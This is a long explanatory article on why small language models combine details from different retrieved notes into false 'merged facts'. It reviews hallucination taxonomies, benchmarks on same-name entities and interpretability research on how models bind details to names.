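# Why small language models merge details from separate memory fragments into false facts

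## What a merged fact is and how fragments reach a small model

A small language model is a program that writes text and has up to about 8 billion parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. At that size it runs on one ordinary graphics card, or even on a phone. Developers often have such models answer questions from short notes, which other software has extracted from documents or past conversations. When answering, the model can take a detail from a note about one person or thing and attach it to another. The result is a merged fact, a false statement that combines details from true notes about different people or things.

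Researchers classify merged facts as hallucinations, which are plausible statements that are false or unsupported. More specifically, a merged fact is a faithfulness error, meaning that the text given to the model does not support what the model wrote. Merged facts are hard to catch because a reader who checks each detail separately will find all of them in the notes.

### From document to completion

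The source material is usually too long to give the model whole, so software first cuts each document into chunks, passages short enough to store and search. For *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline to resemble those that companies run. It used chunks of 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and neighbouring chunks overlapped by 25 tokens. A cut can separate a sentence from the name it depends on. In one of their cases, a chunk contained "In addition, the country faces the Pacific Ocean", while the name of the country, the Philippines, was in a different chunk.

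Next, a language model reads each chunk, or each stretch of conversation, and writes memory fragments, which are short notes, usually one bullet point each. *ConsistencyGate* (2026), a study of how to keep false notes out of an assistant's memory, gives a typical instruction: "Extract atomic, self-contained facts from the following context."

Self-contained is the hard part. *Self-Evolving LLM Memory Extraction Across Heterogeneous Tasks* (2026) reproduces the prompt of Mem0, a memory system for AI assistants, and among its model answers are the two notes "Name is John" and "Is a Software engineer". The note about the job has no subject. That does no harm while every note concerns the same user. In a list that mixes several people, only its position would tie the job to John. Some designers guard against this: the instructions for the 0.6-billion-parameter note-writer in *MemReader* (2026)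 include strict rules on resolving references, which in practice means writing a name where the speaker said "she". (The note-writing step also makes mistakes of its own, and these then enter the store as if they were true.)

Some systems store memories in forms other than bullets. *KV-LTM* (2026) contrasts extracted facts like Mem0's with graphs, which store entities and the links between them, and with running summaries, which compress the whole history. A graph stores the link between a person and an attribute explicitly, while a bullet conveys it only through its wording.

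When a question arrives, a search picks some of the stored text. In the pipeline of Leung and colleagues, which uses the chunks directly instead of writing notes, one model selects the eight chunks most similar to the question, another re-ranks them and keeps five, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes the answer. Because the search selects by similarity, a question about one manager tends to bring back text about several managers, which is easy for the model to confuse.

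Finally, software lists the selected fragments in the prompt, under a heading such as "Retrieved memories", and adds the question. The model then writes a completion, the text it produces in response to one prompt. The template in *ConsistencyGate* specifies a completion of one to five words, but many applications need a paragraph.

### Why small models do this work

The most obvious reason to use a small model is that it costs less to run. The computation needed for each word grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs about a ninth as much as a 70-billion-parameter one. Less computation also makes small models faster. *MemArena* (2026) timed assistants running on a personal AI computer as they answered from stored memories. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model and the slowest search method, the first word arrived after 160 milliseconds, and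 the search took 54% of that time. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the same search took 3.3% of the time. If the search itself took equally long in both cases, the larger model's first word arrived after about 2.6 seconds.

Privacy matters at least as much for personal assistants. *MemX* (2026) describes a memory system that runs on the user's own machine, and lists stronger privacy among the advantages, along with lower delay and independence from changes in someone else's infrastructure. But a phone has little room for a model. One with eight billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, and about 4 gigabytes after heavy compression.

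The same shortage explains why memories are stored as notes. According to *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (2026), the working state that a model keeps for every past turn of a conversation can rival the model's weights in size within weeks of use. *From Volume to Value* (2026) treats storing all of a user's raw data on the device as infeasible, and keeps only the parts that bear on the user's preferences. So systems that run small models also tend to store memories as short fragments.

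### A worked example

Suppose a firm's assistant has drawn four bullets from four different chunks, say a newsletter, a handover memo, a staff list and the minutes of a meeting:

- Mara Olsen joined in 2019, works in Bergen and runs payroll.
- Tomas Reid joined in 2021, works in Leeds and manages the warehouse.
- Ines Duarte joined in 2016, works in Porto and negotiates supplier contracts.
- Karim Haddad joined in 2023, works in Lyon and maintains the website.

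A user asks who deals with suppliers, and the model writes, "Ines Duarte, who joined in 2016, negotiates supplier contracts from the Leeds office." Duarte's name, the year she joined and the supplier contracts come from her bullet, but the Leeds office comes from Reid's. The sentence is a merged fact because it is false even though every detail in it has a source.

Suppose the model writes "Ines Duarte has worked in Porto since 2016." According to her bullet, she joined the firm in 2016 and works in Porto, but she may have moved there last year. This is a single-source error because the model misread one fragment and used no other. The term also covers cases where the model repeats a mistake in a fragment. If the minutes gave 2018 but the note-writer wrote 2016, "joined in 2016" is also a single-source error.

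An invented detail is another kind of error, as in "Ines Duarte negotiates supplier contracts in Portuguese and Spanish." The model added the languages, which appear in none of the four bullets, though Porto may have suggested them.

The categories are harder to separate than the examples suggest. "Duarte joined in 2018" fits two definitions because it distorts her bullet and gives a year that appears in none of the bullets. "Duarte joined in 2021" counts as a merged fact because 2021 is Reid's year, although the model might have garbled 2016 and produced 2021 by chance. The labels describe where the words could have come from and cannot show what happened inside the model.

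A model can also combine fragments correctly. "Olsen and Duarte both joined before 2020" draws on two bullets and is true, and people often give the model several notes at once to get answers like that.

### How the chances add up

The four bullets contain 12 details. Each could attach to any of the four people, so there are 48 possible pairings, 12 true and 36 false. All 36 false pairings would read as ordinary sentences, since anyone on the list could work in Leeds or run payroll. In general, *n* people with *k* attributes each give *nk* true pairings and *nk*(*n* − 1) false ones. Doubling the list to eight people raises the number of false pairings from 36 to 168.

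A model does not pick pairings at random, so that count is not a probability. How often a user sees a merged fact depends on how often the model attaches a detail to the wrong person and how many details the completion contains. Suppose each detail independently has a 3% chance of being attached to the wrong person. A completion with ten details then has a 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%, chance of containing at least one such error. With twenty details, the chance is about 46%. A five-word answer has room for only one or two details, so it will usually contain none of these errors.

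Treating the errors as independent is an oversimplification. A model that starts describing Reid under Duarte's name will probably continue for the rest of the sentence. This clustering leaves the average at 0.3 wrong details per completion but concentrates them in fewer completions. If the ten details were always either all right or all wrong, only 3% of completions would contain an error.

The 3% slip rate is an assumption, and it may be too low for many small models. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tested 16 public models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In each trial, the model read a list of eight made-up pairs, each joining a noun to an action word, followed by 64 random tokens. It then had to name the action word paired with one of the nouns. Qwen2.5-14B was right 97.9% of the time and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 94.3%. The other 14 models got between 63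 and 178 of 200 trials wrong. Even at the OLMo model's slip rate of 5.7%, 44% of completions with ten independent details would contain at least one error.

The comparison is loose, though. Random tokens are harsher than anything in a normal prompt, and several of the models, such as the Pythia and OPT families, are old. The answer was one word from a pool of 25, and only eight of those words were on the list, so a wrong answer was not always a word that belonged to another noun.

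### Where published taxonomies put the error

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) sets out a widely used division between intrinsic hallucinations, which conflict with the source text, and extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. Merged facts can be either. The claim that Duarte's office is in Leeds is intrinsic because her own bullet gives Porto as her workplace. If the bullet didn't mention Porto, the same claim would be extrinsic, although the mistake would be the same. The survey's other division, between factuality and faithfulness, keeps merged facts together but puts them in the same broad class as every other departure from the source.

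Authors use the term "amalgamated hallucination" in different senses. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses it for false statements that combine true ones the model learned in training. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, OLMo-7B included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men, because the common association overrode the rarer condition. In the paper's fine-tuning tests, larger models generally made more errors. When the training data held 100 common cases for each rare one, the hallucination rate on questions about the dates of events was 26.3% for the 410-million-parameter Pythia and 70.5% for Llama-2-7B. The models had learned these facts in training rather than reading them in the prompt, so the result does not show that larger models also confuse bullets in a prompt more often. It is still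 a reason not to assume that every kind of merging becomes less common as models get larger.

Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, applies the same term to wrongly combined facts or conditions within a single prompt. This is close to a merged fact, but Cossio gives no worked example. A separate entry covers dialogue in which a model mixes up the names or relations of people mentioned earlier, so the same confusion could fit either entry, depending on whether the notes came from a document or a chat. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) illustrates the term with advice to apply insulin to the skin, for a patient who has both diabetes and a skin infection. In this example, the model mixes up two treatments for one person.

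In March 2026, Leung and colleagues presented a taxonomy of 16 types of retrieval error at a computational linguistics conference. Merging is not one of the types, but one of their examples is a clear case of it. A model was asked what sentences two defendants, Q. Ruiz and M. Ward, had received. It answered that Ward got four years and that Ruiz had the right to appeal "this judgment" within 30 days. Ruiz had actually received five years, in a separate case. Leung and colleagues explain that the model treated facts about the two defendants as related and combined them. They use the example to illustrate "Misinterpretation", a type that covers any misuse of retrieved text, including errors that involve only one source.

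Of 832 wrong answers on an English test set, the automatic classifier labelled 178 as misinterpretation and only 34 as fabricated content. When the researchers improved the chunking and passed more chunks to the model, the total number of wrong answers fell to 534, but misinterpretations fell only to 164. Better search therefore seems to reduce misinterpretations only slightly. We don't know how many of the 178 were merged facts, and the 178 is itself a rough figure, because the classifier matched human judgement on the error type only 40.3% of the time.

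*Phantom Merge* (Zhu, Guo and Dong, 2026) comes closest to separating the three errors. It studies agents, which are programs built on a language model that search and act over many steps before reporting back. An agent chooses one item, such as a product, and then describes it. If a claim about that item is supported only by what the agent saw about another item, the paper calls it cross-entity misattribution, its term for a merged fact. A value that contradicts the item's own record and has no other source is a fabrication. A claim with no source and nothing to contradict it is a "pure hallucination", which the paper doesn't count. The paper also includes a type of error missing from the staff example, in which a user asks for a waterproof jacket and the agent describes the jacket it chose as waterproof without evidence.

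### The missing measurement

No study published by early December 2026 appears to measure how many details a small model attaches to the wrong subject when it writes one completion from bullets taken from several texts. The evidence comes from related experiments, each of which differs from this setup in an important way.

Zhu and colleagues count merged facts in larger models, with 31 to 70 billion parameters, and their agents gather evidence through tools instead of reading a list of notes. Across four kinds of task, between 0.4% and 54.1% of runs contained at least one phantom merge. That range covers all subtypes of phantom merge, not just merged facts. In telecom support, Qwen3-32B made faulty claims in 54.1% of its runs and Llama-3.3-70B in 27.4%, and all of these claims were cross-entity misattributions. Mixtral-8x7B had faults in 34.0% of its airline runs, but 0.0% of them were cross-entity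 misattributions.

Zhao, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *TASK Memory*, tested five models closer to the size in question, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, but put only one note in the prompt. They asked about a different subject from the note's, choosing questions that the model answered correctly without the note. With the note present, the models gave its answer for the wrong subject in 5.3% to 24.3% of cases, compared with at most 0.9% without it. Qwen3-8B, one of the two smallest, had the highest rate. These results show that a model can attach a detail to the wrong subject, but here the question supplied that subject, and there was no second fragment to merge with.

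Other work tests whether models can combine evidence but doesn't isolate merged facts. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) labels failures to integrate evidence. On one controlled set, the label applied to 32.5% of answers from Gemma3-12B and 4.5% of those from Qwen3-14B, although the models are similar in size. Both are somewhat too big to count as small, and an answer could presumably get the label by leaving a fact out. *MemFail* (2026) includes suitable questions, which require several separately stored facts. But those facts are all preferences of one first-person user, so the test can't show whether a model assigns one person's details to another.

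## Documents about different people with the same name

A model has less information to tell two people apart when they share a name than when their names differ, as with Ines Duarte and Tomas Reid. Researchers have used shared names to provoke confusion and count how often it occurs. Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) measured it directly in an early study, *AmbigDocs*, with a separate category for answers that merge namesakes. They tested five models, two of which had 7 billion parameters and so count as small.

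### Building the test

Wikipedia's disambiguation pages list the articles that a single name could refer to. Lee, Ye and Choi cut those articles into 100-word passages, roughly the size of the chunks in Leung and colleagues' pipeline. For each name, they looked for two passages that were about different namesakes but shared a run of four to nine words. A shorter overlap suggested unrelated topics, and a longer one suggested near-identical text.

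A language model then wrote a question with a different answer in each of the two passages, such as "What is the state where Judge Day was born?" GPT-4 wrote the first 1,500 questions. The researchers kept the 983 that passed their filters, used GPT-4's output to train the cheaper Llama2-13b, and had that model write the rest. They also searched the remaining passages for other namesakes with an answer to the same question. The final dataset has 36,098 questions with an average of 2.92 answers each, and its namesakes include lakes, temples and albums as well as people. A manual check of 100 questions found faults in about 6%, usually a wrong reference answer.

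In the main test, each model read a question and up to five relevant passages in random order, and was told to use only those passages. Each passage began with the full title of its article, such as "Lake Whitney (Texas)", which gave the model enough information to tell the namesakes apart. The question didn't specify which namesake it meant. For example, there were three judges called Day, so a good answer had to cover all three and make clear which was which.

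A small model writing from bullets faces a similar task, but the passages are longer than bullets and each namesake contributes only one relevant detail. The questions are also ambiguous on purpose, whereas users usually have one person in mind.

### Five kinds of answer

A program sorted the answers by matching words. Suppose that *m* namesakes have an answer in the passages. Let *p* be the number of those answers that the model gave along with the distinguishing part of the namesake's name, such as "Felix", and *u* the number that it gave without it. The categories are:

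- complete, if *p* = *m*
- partial, if *p* is at least 1 but less than *m*, and *u* = 0
- ambiguous, if *p* = 0 and *u* = 1
- no answer, if *p* and *u* are both 0
- merged, in all other cases.

An answer counts as merged if it gives two or more details under the shared name alone, as in "Judge Day was born in Alabama, Rhode Island, and Ohio," or if it names one judge properly and adds another's birthplace without saying whose it is. On 500 sample answers, the program agreed with a human annotator almost as well as two annotators agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.83 between the program and the annotator and 0.85 between the two annotators.

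One question was when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy from December 1929 to December 1930. GPT-4 gave both men's dates under their full names, which is a complete answer. Mistral-7b gave only Felix Grundy's, with his full name, so its answer was partial. Llama2-13b and GPT-3.5 gave the same dates for "Senator Grundy", which is ambiguous. Llama2-7b wrote that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838, which a reader would take to mean that one man sat in the Senate twice, a century apart. Here *p* is 0 and *u* is 2, so the answer is merged.

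### One passage or several

To test whether the models had simply misread the passages, Lee, Ye and Choi ran the same questions with only one relevant passage in the prompt. Their main score, entity-answer recall, is calculated for each namesake by multiplying the share of the answer's words that appear in the model's output by the share of the name's distinguishing words that appear there. These products are then averaged. The five models scored between 0.76 and 0.84 with one passage and between 0.23 and 0.47 with several.

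Part of that drop comes from the scoring. When there was only one passage, the researchers also accepted the shared name, since there was nobody else it could refer to. Answer recall, which ignores names, is a fairer comparison. It fell from a range of 0.77 to 0.86 with one passage to a range of 0.39 to 0.63 with more than one. The models could therefore find most of these details in a single passage, so single-source errors explain only a small part of the problem.

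Merging accounts for less than half of the loss, though. A model also scores badly if it leaves out two of the three judges, and partial answers were the most common kind for four of the five models. The models seem to have invented little, since on average at least 84% of the words in each model's answers also appeared in the passages.

### How often the models merged, and what examples changed

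The researchers repeated the test with two worked examples in the prompt. In one, the question was where the Griswold House is, and the sample answer opened with a statement that the passages mention two Griswold Houses, then gave each one's full name and location. The paper gives the rates with these examples and the change from the rates without them, so readers can subtract to get the original rates.

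| Model | Complete, no examples | Complete, two examples | Merged, no examples | Merged, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 26.9% | 20.3% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Mistral-7b | 32.8% | 43.5% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Llama2-13b | 12.9% | 21.5% | 23.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.0% | 10.1% | 20.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4 | 38.9% | 58.6% | 21.0% | 12.8% |

Without examples, all five models merged people with the same name in about a fifth of their answers. GPT-4 did no better than Llama2-7b, and Mistral, the other 7-billion-parameter model, had the lowest rate. The two Llama2 models were the only ones from the same family, and the smaller one's rate was two percentage points lower.

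These rates don't account for how much each model attempted. A model can merge namesakes only if it reports details about more than one of them. GPT-3.5's answers averaged 18 words and often covered one person, while GPT-4's averaged 40. A rough correction is to count only complete and merged answers, which always contain at least two details, though this leaves out partial answers that covered, say, two namesakes out of four. Of the answers counted, 74% of GPT-3.5's were merged, compared with 44% of Llama2-7b's, 37% of Mistral's and 35% of GPT-4's, so a small model, Mistral, came close to GPT-4 on this measure too.

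The examples affected the models differently. GPT-4's merged rate fell from 21.0% to 12.8%. It answered only 500 of the 7,220 test questions, so each figure is uncertain by about three or four points, but a drop of eight points is too large to be chance. Llama2-7b did not improve, and it gave complete answers less often. Mistral's rate of complete answers rose by almost 11 points, but its merged rate did not change. The examples apparently led it to cover more of the namesakes, and most of the gain came from answers that would otherwise have been partial.

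These results are weak evidence that large models can learn from examples to distinguish people with the same name and small models can't. GPT-4 is only one model, and it differs from the others in its training as well as its size. Llama2-13b and GPT-3.5 merged people almost as often with examples as without. Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b responded quite differently to the examples, though they are about the same size. The results do suggest that a developer shouldn't expect two good examples to fix merging in a 7-billion-parameter model, at least not in one from 2023.

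### A merged answer is weaker than a merged fact

"Judge Day was born in Alabama, Rhode Island, and Ohio" is misleading because it combines details about different judges under one name, though each state is correct for some Judge Day. The Grundy answer goes further, because "and again" turns two careers into one. "Felix Grundy served from 1929 to 1930" is worse than either, because it gives a particular man someone else's dates, as in the example of Duarte and the Leeds office. The 21% rate of merged answers is therefore not the rate at which the model produces merged facts.

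The program would also miss full swaps. It checks whether the words of a name and of an answer both appear somewhere in the text, not whether they belong together. If a model exchanged the two senators' dates, *p* would be 2 and the answer would count as complete. Lee, Ye and Choi knew this and found no full swaps in the 600 outputs they inspected. If those outputs were a fair sample, the true rate was probably below 0.5%.

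The program would label a one-way swap ambiguous. For example, "Felix Grundy served from 1929 to 1930" contains Joseph's dates without the word "Joseph", so *p* is 0 and *u* is 1. Between 4% and 23% of the answers without examples got this label. Most of them are probably like the "Senator Grundy" answers above, with a correct date and no first name, but the paper gives no count of one-way swaps, which are the closest match to a merged fact.

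The categories also do not show whether a model lost track of which dates belong to which senator (a binding failure) or merely left out the first names.

### Newer models

Llama2 and GPT-3.5 are long out of date. Later tests with namesakes cover newer models, but most measure whether an answer is complete and no longer separately count how often models merge people who share a name.

In *Who's Who*, Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2024) used 5,152 questions about Wikipedia subjects with the same name, such as "What is George Washington's occupation?", where the name belongs to the president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist. They gave the models each text alone, then all the texts together, then all the texts with examples and a warning that the texts might conflict. An answer was correct if it included every expected item. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the four small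 models, with two large ones for comparison.

| Model | One text | Several texts | Several, with warning and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 91.8 | 12.7 | 34.4 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 91.9 | 22.0 | 50.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.5 | 44.5 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.2 | 72.4 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97.8 | 83.8 | 86.1 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 95.9 | 28.2 | 66.8 |

With one text, the small models did about as well as the large ones. With several, model family mattered more than size, and Llama 3 8B beat a Qwen model nine times as large by 44 points. Among the Qwen1.5 models, size mattered mainly when the prompt included the warning and examples. Without them, the 7, 14, 32 and 72-billion-parameter versions scored 22.0%, 9.9%, 21.0% and 28.2%. With them, the scores rose steadily with size, from 50.2% to 66.8%. This fits GPT-4's improvement in AmbigDocs, but Pham and colleagues added the warning and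 examples together, so their results don't show which of the two helped.

Most of the failures did not involve merged facts. For each model, Pham and colleagues read up to 100 answers that missed every expected item. Gemma 7B declined to answer in 92% of its cases, usually citing a lack of information, and Qwen1.5 72B often picked one person and ignored the rest. The scoring would have counted an answer that merged different people as correct, such as a sentence describing George Washington as a president, an inventor and a trombonist.

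In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) ran newer models on 1,000 questions from AmbigDocs. A response passed if it gave every correct answer and no wrong one, even if it didn't say which namesake each answer was about. Llama3.3-70B passed on 54.2% of the questions, GPT-4o-mini on 51.5% and Qwen2.5-72B on 41.2%. These scores can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 38.9% complete answers, because those had to identify the namesakes.

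They then tried giving each passage to a separate copy of the model. The copies answered independently, another call to the model combined their answers, and the copies could revise their answers in up to three rounds. Scores rose by 4 points for Llama3.3-70B and by 11.5 points for each of the other models. At least in the first round, a copy that reads about only one Senator Grundy has no second senator to confuse him with. Details from different passages could still be merged when the answers were combined, but the scoring would not have detected this.

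The most recent results for small models come from RAMDocs, a harder set that Wang and colleagues built from AmbigDocs. It has 500 questions with one to three correct answers each, and it adds irrelevant passages and passages in which the researchers replaced the right answer with a false one. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five models given up to five of these passages per question. Under the same strict scoring, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B each answered 18.2% of the questions correctly, Qwen3-8B 14.6%, and a Llama 8B model trained for reasoning 14.0%. A compressed Llama-3.1-70B scored 21.6%.

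The 70-billion-parameter model scored 3.4 points higher than the 4-billion-parameter one, a difference of 17 questions out of 500, which may be chance. Qwen3-8B scored lower than the smaller Qwen3 model by about the same margin. The prompt probably affects scores by more than either gap. Llama3.3-70B, which is closely related to the largest model here, scored 32.6% on RAMDocs when Wang and colleagues ran it with their own prompt and all the passages. When Lee, Eo and colleagues told Mistral-7B to give every supported answer, its score rose by one to three points.

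They also tested the models on questions with a single correct answer, using Google results that partly disagreed. Qwen3-8B answered 70.0% correctly and Llama-3.1-70B 69.6%. So a current small model can be as good as a large one at picking the correct answer from conflicting pages, but still do badly when it has to report on several namesakes while ignoring false passages.

In *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025), Ji, Li and colleagues had the models search Wikipedia. A typical question was which actors in the film *Heat* have won an Academy Award, when several films have that title. On 1,800 questions of this kind, Qwen3-4B gave exactly the right set of answers 3% of the time, Qwen3-8B 5% and GPT-5 13%. Most of the answers they gave were correct (84% for Qwen3-4B, 85% for Qwen3-8B and 91% for GPT-5), and for the two Qwen models that share was no lower than on questions without a shared name. Shared names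 mostly made the models miss correct answers. Qwen3-8B found 39% of the correct answers when a name was shared and 55% when it wasn't, though the two sets of questions also differed in other ways.

### Namesakes in stored notes

Colleagues often share a first name, and work documents may have similar titles. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) reports that such collisions led AI agents to act on the wrong person or item. In a system that answers from notes, the confusion can start before the model writes anything.

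In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, Deng and Sinchaisri (2026) describe a user typing a message to a colleague, Alex Chen, about the time of their meeting, while the assistant's memory may also hold a meeting time for another Alex. They generated 1,200 half-written messages of this sort and checked which stored facts a search would place in the prompt. The search included a namesake's detail in 145 cases (12.1%). All of these were among the 223 messages in which the name fitted more than one person, a rate of 65% for that group. In 94 of the 145, the right fact ranked first and the namesake's ranked lower, so a developer who checked only the top result would have missed the error.

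A search that matched words and took into account who was in the conversation included a detail about a namesake in 12.8% of prompts, while one that compared meanings did so in 16.4%. When Deng and Sinchaisri gave prompts with errors to two language models, the errors also appeared in the models' output.

*DISCERN* (Ahuja, Tanov and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to merged facts. It used invented pairs of companies with nearly identical names, such as Zephyron Cloud Solutions, with revenue of $5.1 billion, and Zephyron Cloud Systems, with $18 million. For 71 questions about one company in a pair, the answer had to be correct and include no details from the other. A system that extracts facts into notes and retrieves the ten most similar got 87.3% of these right, compared with 97.6% of questions about facts that had not changed. The best system on the company pairs got 90.1%.

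Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote the answers, is far larger than any model that runs on a phone, so size did not remove the problem. The 87.3% score reflects nine wrong answers out of 71, but it is unclear how many were leakage, since some may have been refusals or ordinary mistakes. Another 15 questions used an ambiguous name, and the system should have asked which company the user meant. The note-based system did so on only six.

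The text in all of these tests usually contains something that tells the namesakes apart, but short notes may not. A note-writer that shortens "Felix Grundy" to "Senator Grundy" removes the one word that separates him from Joseph, and no later step can restore it from the name alone. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), a test on historical records from the Mongol world, included five cases in which two different people had identical names. All five models got all five cases wrong when they were given only the names. In one typical case, the two people had incompatible dates, relatives and political settings, but the names alone included none of that information.

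## How a model tracks which detail belongs to whom

Even when every note gives a different full name, the model has to connect each detail with the right name and retrieve that connection when it writes. Researchers call this "binding". Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model that binds correctly will answer "Ann" when asked "Who loves pie?" If it loses the bindings, it still has two names and two foods but can only guess which go together.

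For each token it reads, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called the token's internal state, which it updates layer by layer. It has no table in which to look Ann up. Through attention, a token's state can include information from earlier tokens but not later ones. Because "pie" comes after "Ann", its state can include information about Ann, but the state for "Ann" contains nothing about pie. The model predicts its answer from the state of the last token in the prompt, so the information that distinguishes Ann from anyone else must reach that token first.

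### Three signals that can find the answer

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) investigated what that information is. They tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, including four with 8 billion or fewer. They wrote ten tasks from templates, such as who put which object in which room. The tasks used lists of up to 20 groups of items that belong together. They ran all ten tasks on Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-7b, and two of them on every model.

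Their method was to swap internal states between two prompts. This is the paper's example:

| Place in list | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The researchers ran the model on both prompts and copied the last token's state from the second run into the first, at the layer just before the model retrieves its answer. Without this change, the answer to the first prompt is "tea". With it, the model searched the first list using the state from the question about Ann, so its answer showed how that state identified her food.

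The positional signal is the group's place in the list. Ann comes second in the second prompt, so the copied state points to place two. Joe's group is second in the first prompt, so the model outputs "jam". Earlier studies treated this signal as the main way models find a bound item, though the most convincing of them used only two or three groups.

The lexical signal is the word in the question, here "Ann". The model uses it to find Ann's group wherever it appears in the prompt. Ann's group comes first in the first prompt, so the model answers "ale".

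The reflexive signal points directly to the answer word. "Pie" was the right answer in the second prompt and also appears in the first, so the model answers "pie", even though it is Pete who loves pie in the first prompt. Models need something like this signal because attention can only draw on earlier words. In "Tim loves tea", the model processes "Tim" before "tea", so it can't mark Tim as the tea lover. Instead, it stores a pointer to "Tim" at the word "tea" and follows that pointer to answer "Who loves tea?"

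The researchers tested whether the swap had copied the finished answer, "pie". They changed the second prompt so that its right answer was a word missing from the first, such as "cod". The model did not give that word after a swap at the same layer as before, but it did after a swap one layer later. The earlier state must have held a pointer, which had no target in the first prompt, and only the later state held the answer itself.

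### The middle of a long list

All three signals appeared in every model. With 20 groups, the positional signal determined the answer almost alone when it pointed to the first or last group, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle of the list. There, the lexical signal had more influence when the question asked for the last item in a group, and the reflexive signal had more when it asked for the first. Some answers matched none of the three signals, and these became rarer with distance from the place the positional signal pointed to.

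Gur-Arieh and colleagues put this into a formula that gives each group *i* a score:

*Y*(*i*) = *w*₁ · N(*i*; *p*, σ²) + *w*₂ · [*i* = *l*] + *w*₃ · [*i* = *r*]

Here *p*, *l* and *r* are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive signals each favour exactly one group. N is a bell curve centred on *p*, so the positional signal also favours groups near *p*. Its width, σ, is small near the start and end of the list and larger in the middle. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula's predictions for Gemma-2-2b scored 0.95. A formula that used only position and pointed to exactly one group scored 0.44, worse than giving every group the same chance (0.50).

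The 20% comes from prompts in which the researchers made the three signals disagree, so it is not an accuracy rate. In an ordinary prompt, all three signals point to the same group. When the positional signal agreed with one of the others, the model consistently gave the right item. In an appendix test that seems to have used Gemma-2-2b, the model answered 98% of questions correctly, but only 37% when the researchers blocked its last token from attending to the key word in the question.

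Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not test bulleted lists, so applying their findings to one is an inference. Suppose the staff list has grown to 20 people and Ines Duarte is tenth. If the question and the bullet both contain her name, the lexical signal should lead the model to the right bullet. But the lexical signal has nothing to match if the bullet says only "Negotiates supplier contracts", like the subjectless note about the software engineer, or if the question refers to her in words that no bullet uses. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed the word that the lexical or reflexive signal pointed to, the model fell back on position, and its answers were scattered around the correct position.

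If position were the only signal left, with a standard deviation of two places (an invented figure), the model would choose bullet 10 about 20% of the time, bullets 9 and 11 about 18% each, and bullets 8 and 12 about 12% each. Roughly three-quarters of its errors would come from bullets 8, 9, 11 and 12. Real errors should be much rarer, because the other signals usually work, but they should follow the same pattern, with Duarte's wrong office coming from a nearby bullet more often than from one at the far end of the list. A developer could check this by recording the distance between the two bullets in each merged fact.

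When the researchers put up to 500 tokens of filler between groups, the lexical signal weakened and the positional signal blurred further, especially in the first half of the text. This gives a list of short bullets an advantage over a set of long passages. But the number of groups mattered much more than total length. Short lists padded to the length of a 20-group list still behaved much like short lists. On this evidence, cutting 20 bullets to eight should help more than shortening each one.

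### Two people in one sentence

A note can also describe two people at once. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied how a model represents several characters in a row, mainly using Qwen3-32B, which is four times the size of the largest small models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from internal states, on 10,000 prompts that each described eight characters. From the model's internal states during one character's description, the probe could read that character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait with high accuracy, so if Bob's description follows Alice's, the model's internal state still contains Alice's trait while it processes Bob's.

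The model does not seem to use the extra copy of a detail when it answers simple questions, even though that copy looks like an ideal way for details to leak from one bullet into the next. In the text "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", changing the states for Alice's sentence changed the model's answer about who was tall. Changing the states for Bob's sentence had almost no effect, even though they also contained Alice's trait. The model used the extra copy for other purposes, such as working out who came after Alice.

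The models did fail when the wording forced two bindings onto one word. The test sentences took the form "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model then had to complete a statement about what one of them prepares or consumes. Qwen3-32B, the smallest model in the results, did barely better than chance. Llama-3.3-70B and several larger open models were often wrong too, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually succeeded. When the same facts were split into four sentences, most models were nearly perfect. Bogdan and Lindsey also tried Llama-3.1-8B but left it out because it named neither food nor drinks in most trials. There is no reason to expect a smaller model to do better than Qwen3-32B, so it seems wise for a note-writer to give each person a separate bullet, written as a complete sentence.

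### Accuracy by model size

The mixture of three signals was much the same in models with 2 billion and 72 billion parameters. The one difference Gur-Arieh and colleagues note is that the positional signal became more effective with size in the Qwen family. They give no table of accuracy by size, so their study alone does not show that small models bind details less accurately.

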